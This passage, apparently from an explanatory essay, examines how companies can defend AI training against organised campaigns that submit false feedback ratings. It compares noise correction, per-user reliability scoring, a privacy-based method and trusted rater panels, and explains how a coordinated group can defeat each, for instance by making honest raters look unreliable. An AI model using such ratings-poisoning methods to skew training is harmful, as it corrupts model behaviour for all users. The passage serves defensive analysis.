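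Privacy may also make organising easier in one respect. Members who know that nobody can identify them from the finished model risk less by taking part, so more may join. In Madison's terms, the method increases the number who must act in unison but may reduce the distrust among them. Solanki and colleagues did not test the method on ratings of AI answers, and they leave open whether collectives have more influence through those ratings or through other training data.

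### Training that allows for false ratings

Instead of limiting every rating, a company can train the model in a way that allows for some of them being false. The simplest method is to assume that a certain share of ratings are reversed by mistake and correct for it. If a tenth of ratings are reversed and 60 per cent of the recorded ratings favour an answer, its true support is

(0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 62.5 per cent

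This correction works if the mistakes are random, but it can make an organised attack worse. In the earlier example, where a thousand campaigners cut a style's share to 20 per cent, the same correction would lower it further, to 12.5 per cent, because it increases the lead of whichever side is ahead. It cannot distinguish a coordinated majority of the ratings from a real one.

Judging each user's reliability is better. In Ju and colleagues' simulations of feedback for AI, this undid much of the damage from ordinary trolls, but it failed when only trolls had labelled a certain kind of message. Community Notes failed similarly when bad raters became numerous enough to change its decisions. Both methods treat disagreement with other raters as a sign of unreliability, so an organised group can make honest raters look unreliable on a subject that few others rate.

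*Tuning without Peeking* provides a stronger guarantee, under which an attack becomes harder as the company collects more ratings. But an operator with enough accounts can still supply the false ratings needed.

A company can compare users' ratings with those of people it trusts, rather than with other users' ratings. Meta did this when it relied on paid crowdworkers for BlenderBot, and neither a forum nor a bot farm can easily flood a panel that the company chooses. The panel costs money, and its members have to know enough about the subject to notice when a popular answer is wrong. The company can also mistake an honest minority for an attack. If speakers of a regional dialect all complain that a chatbot misunderstands them, and nobody on the panel speaks it, their ratings will look false, and the company may discard feedback from the only people who could have reported the fault.
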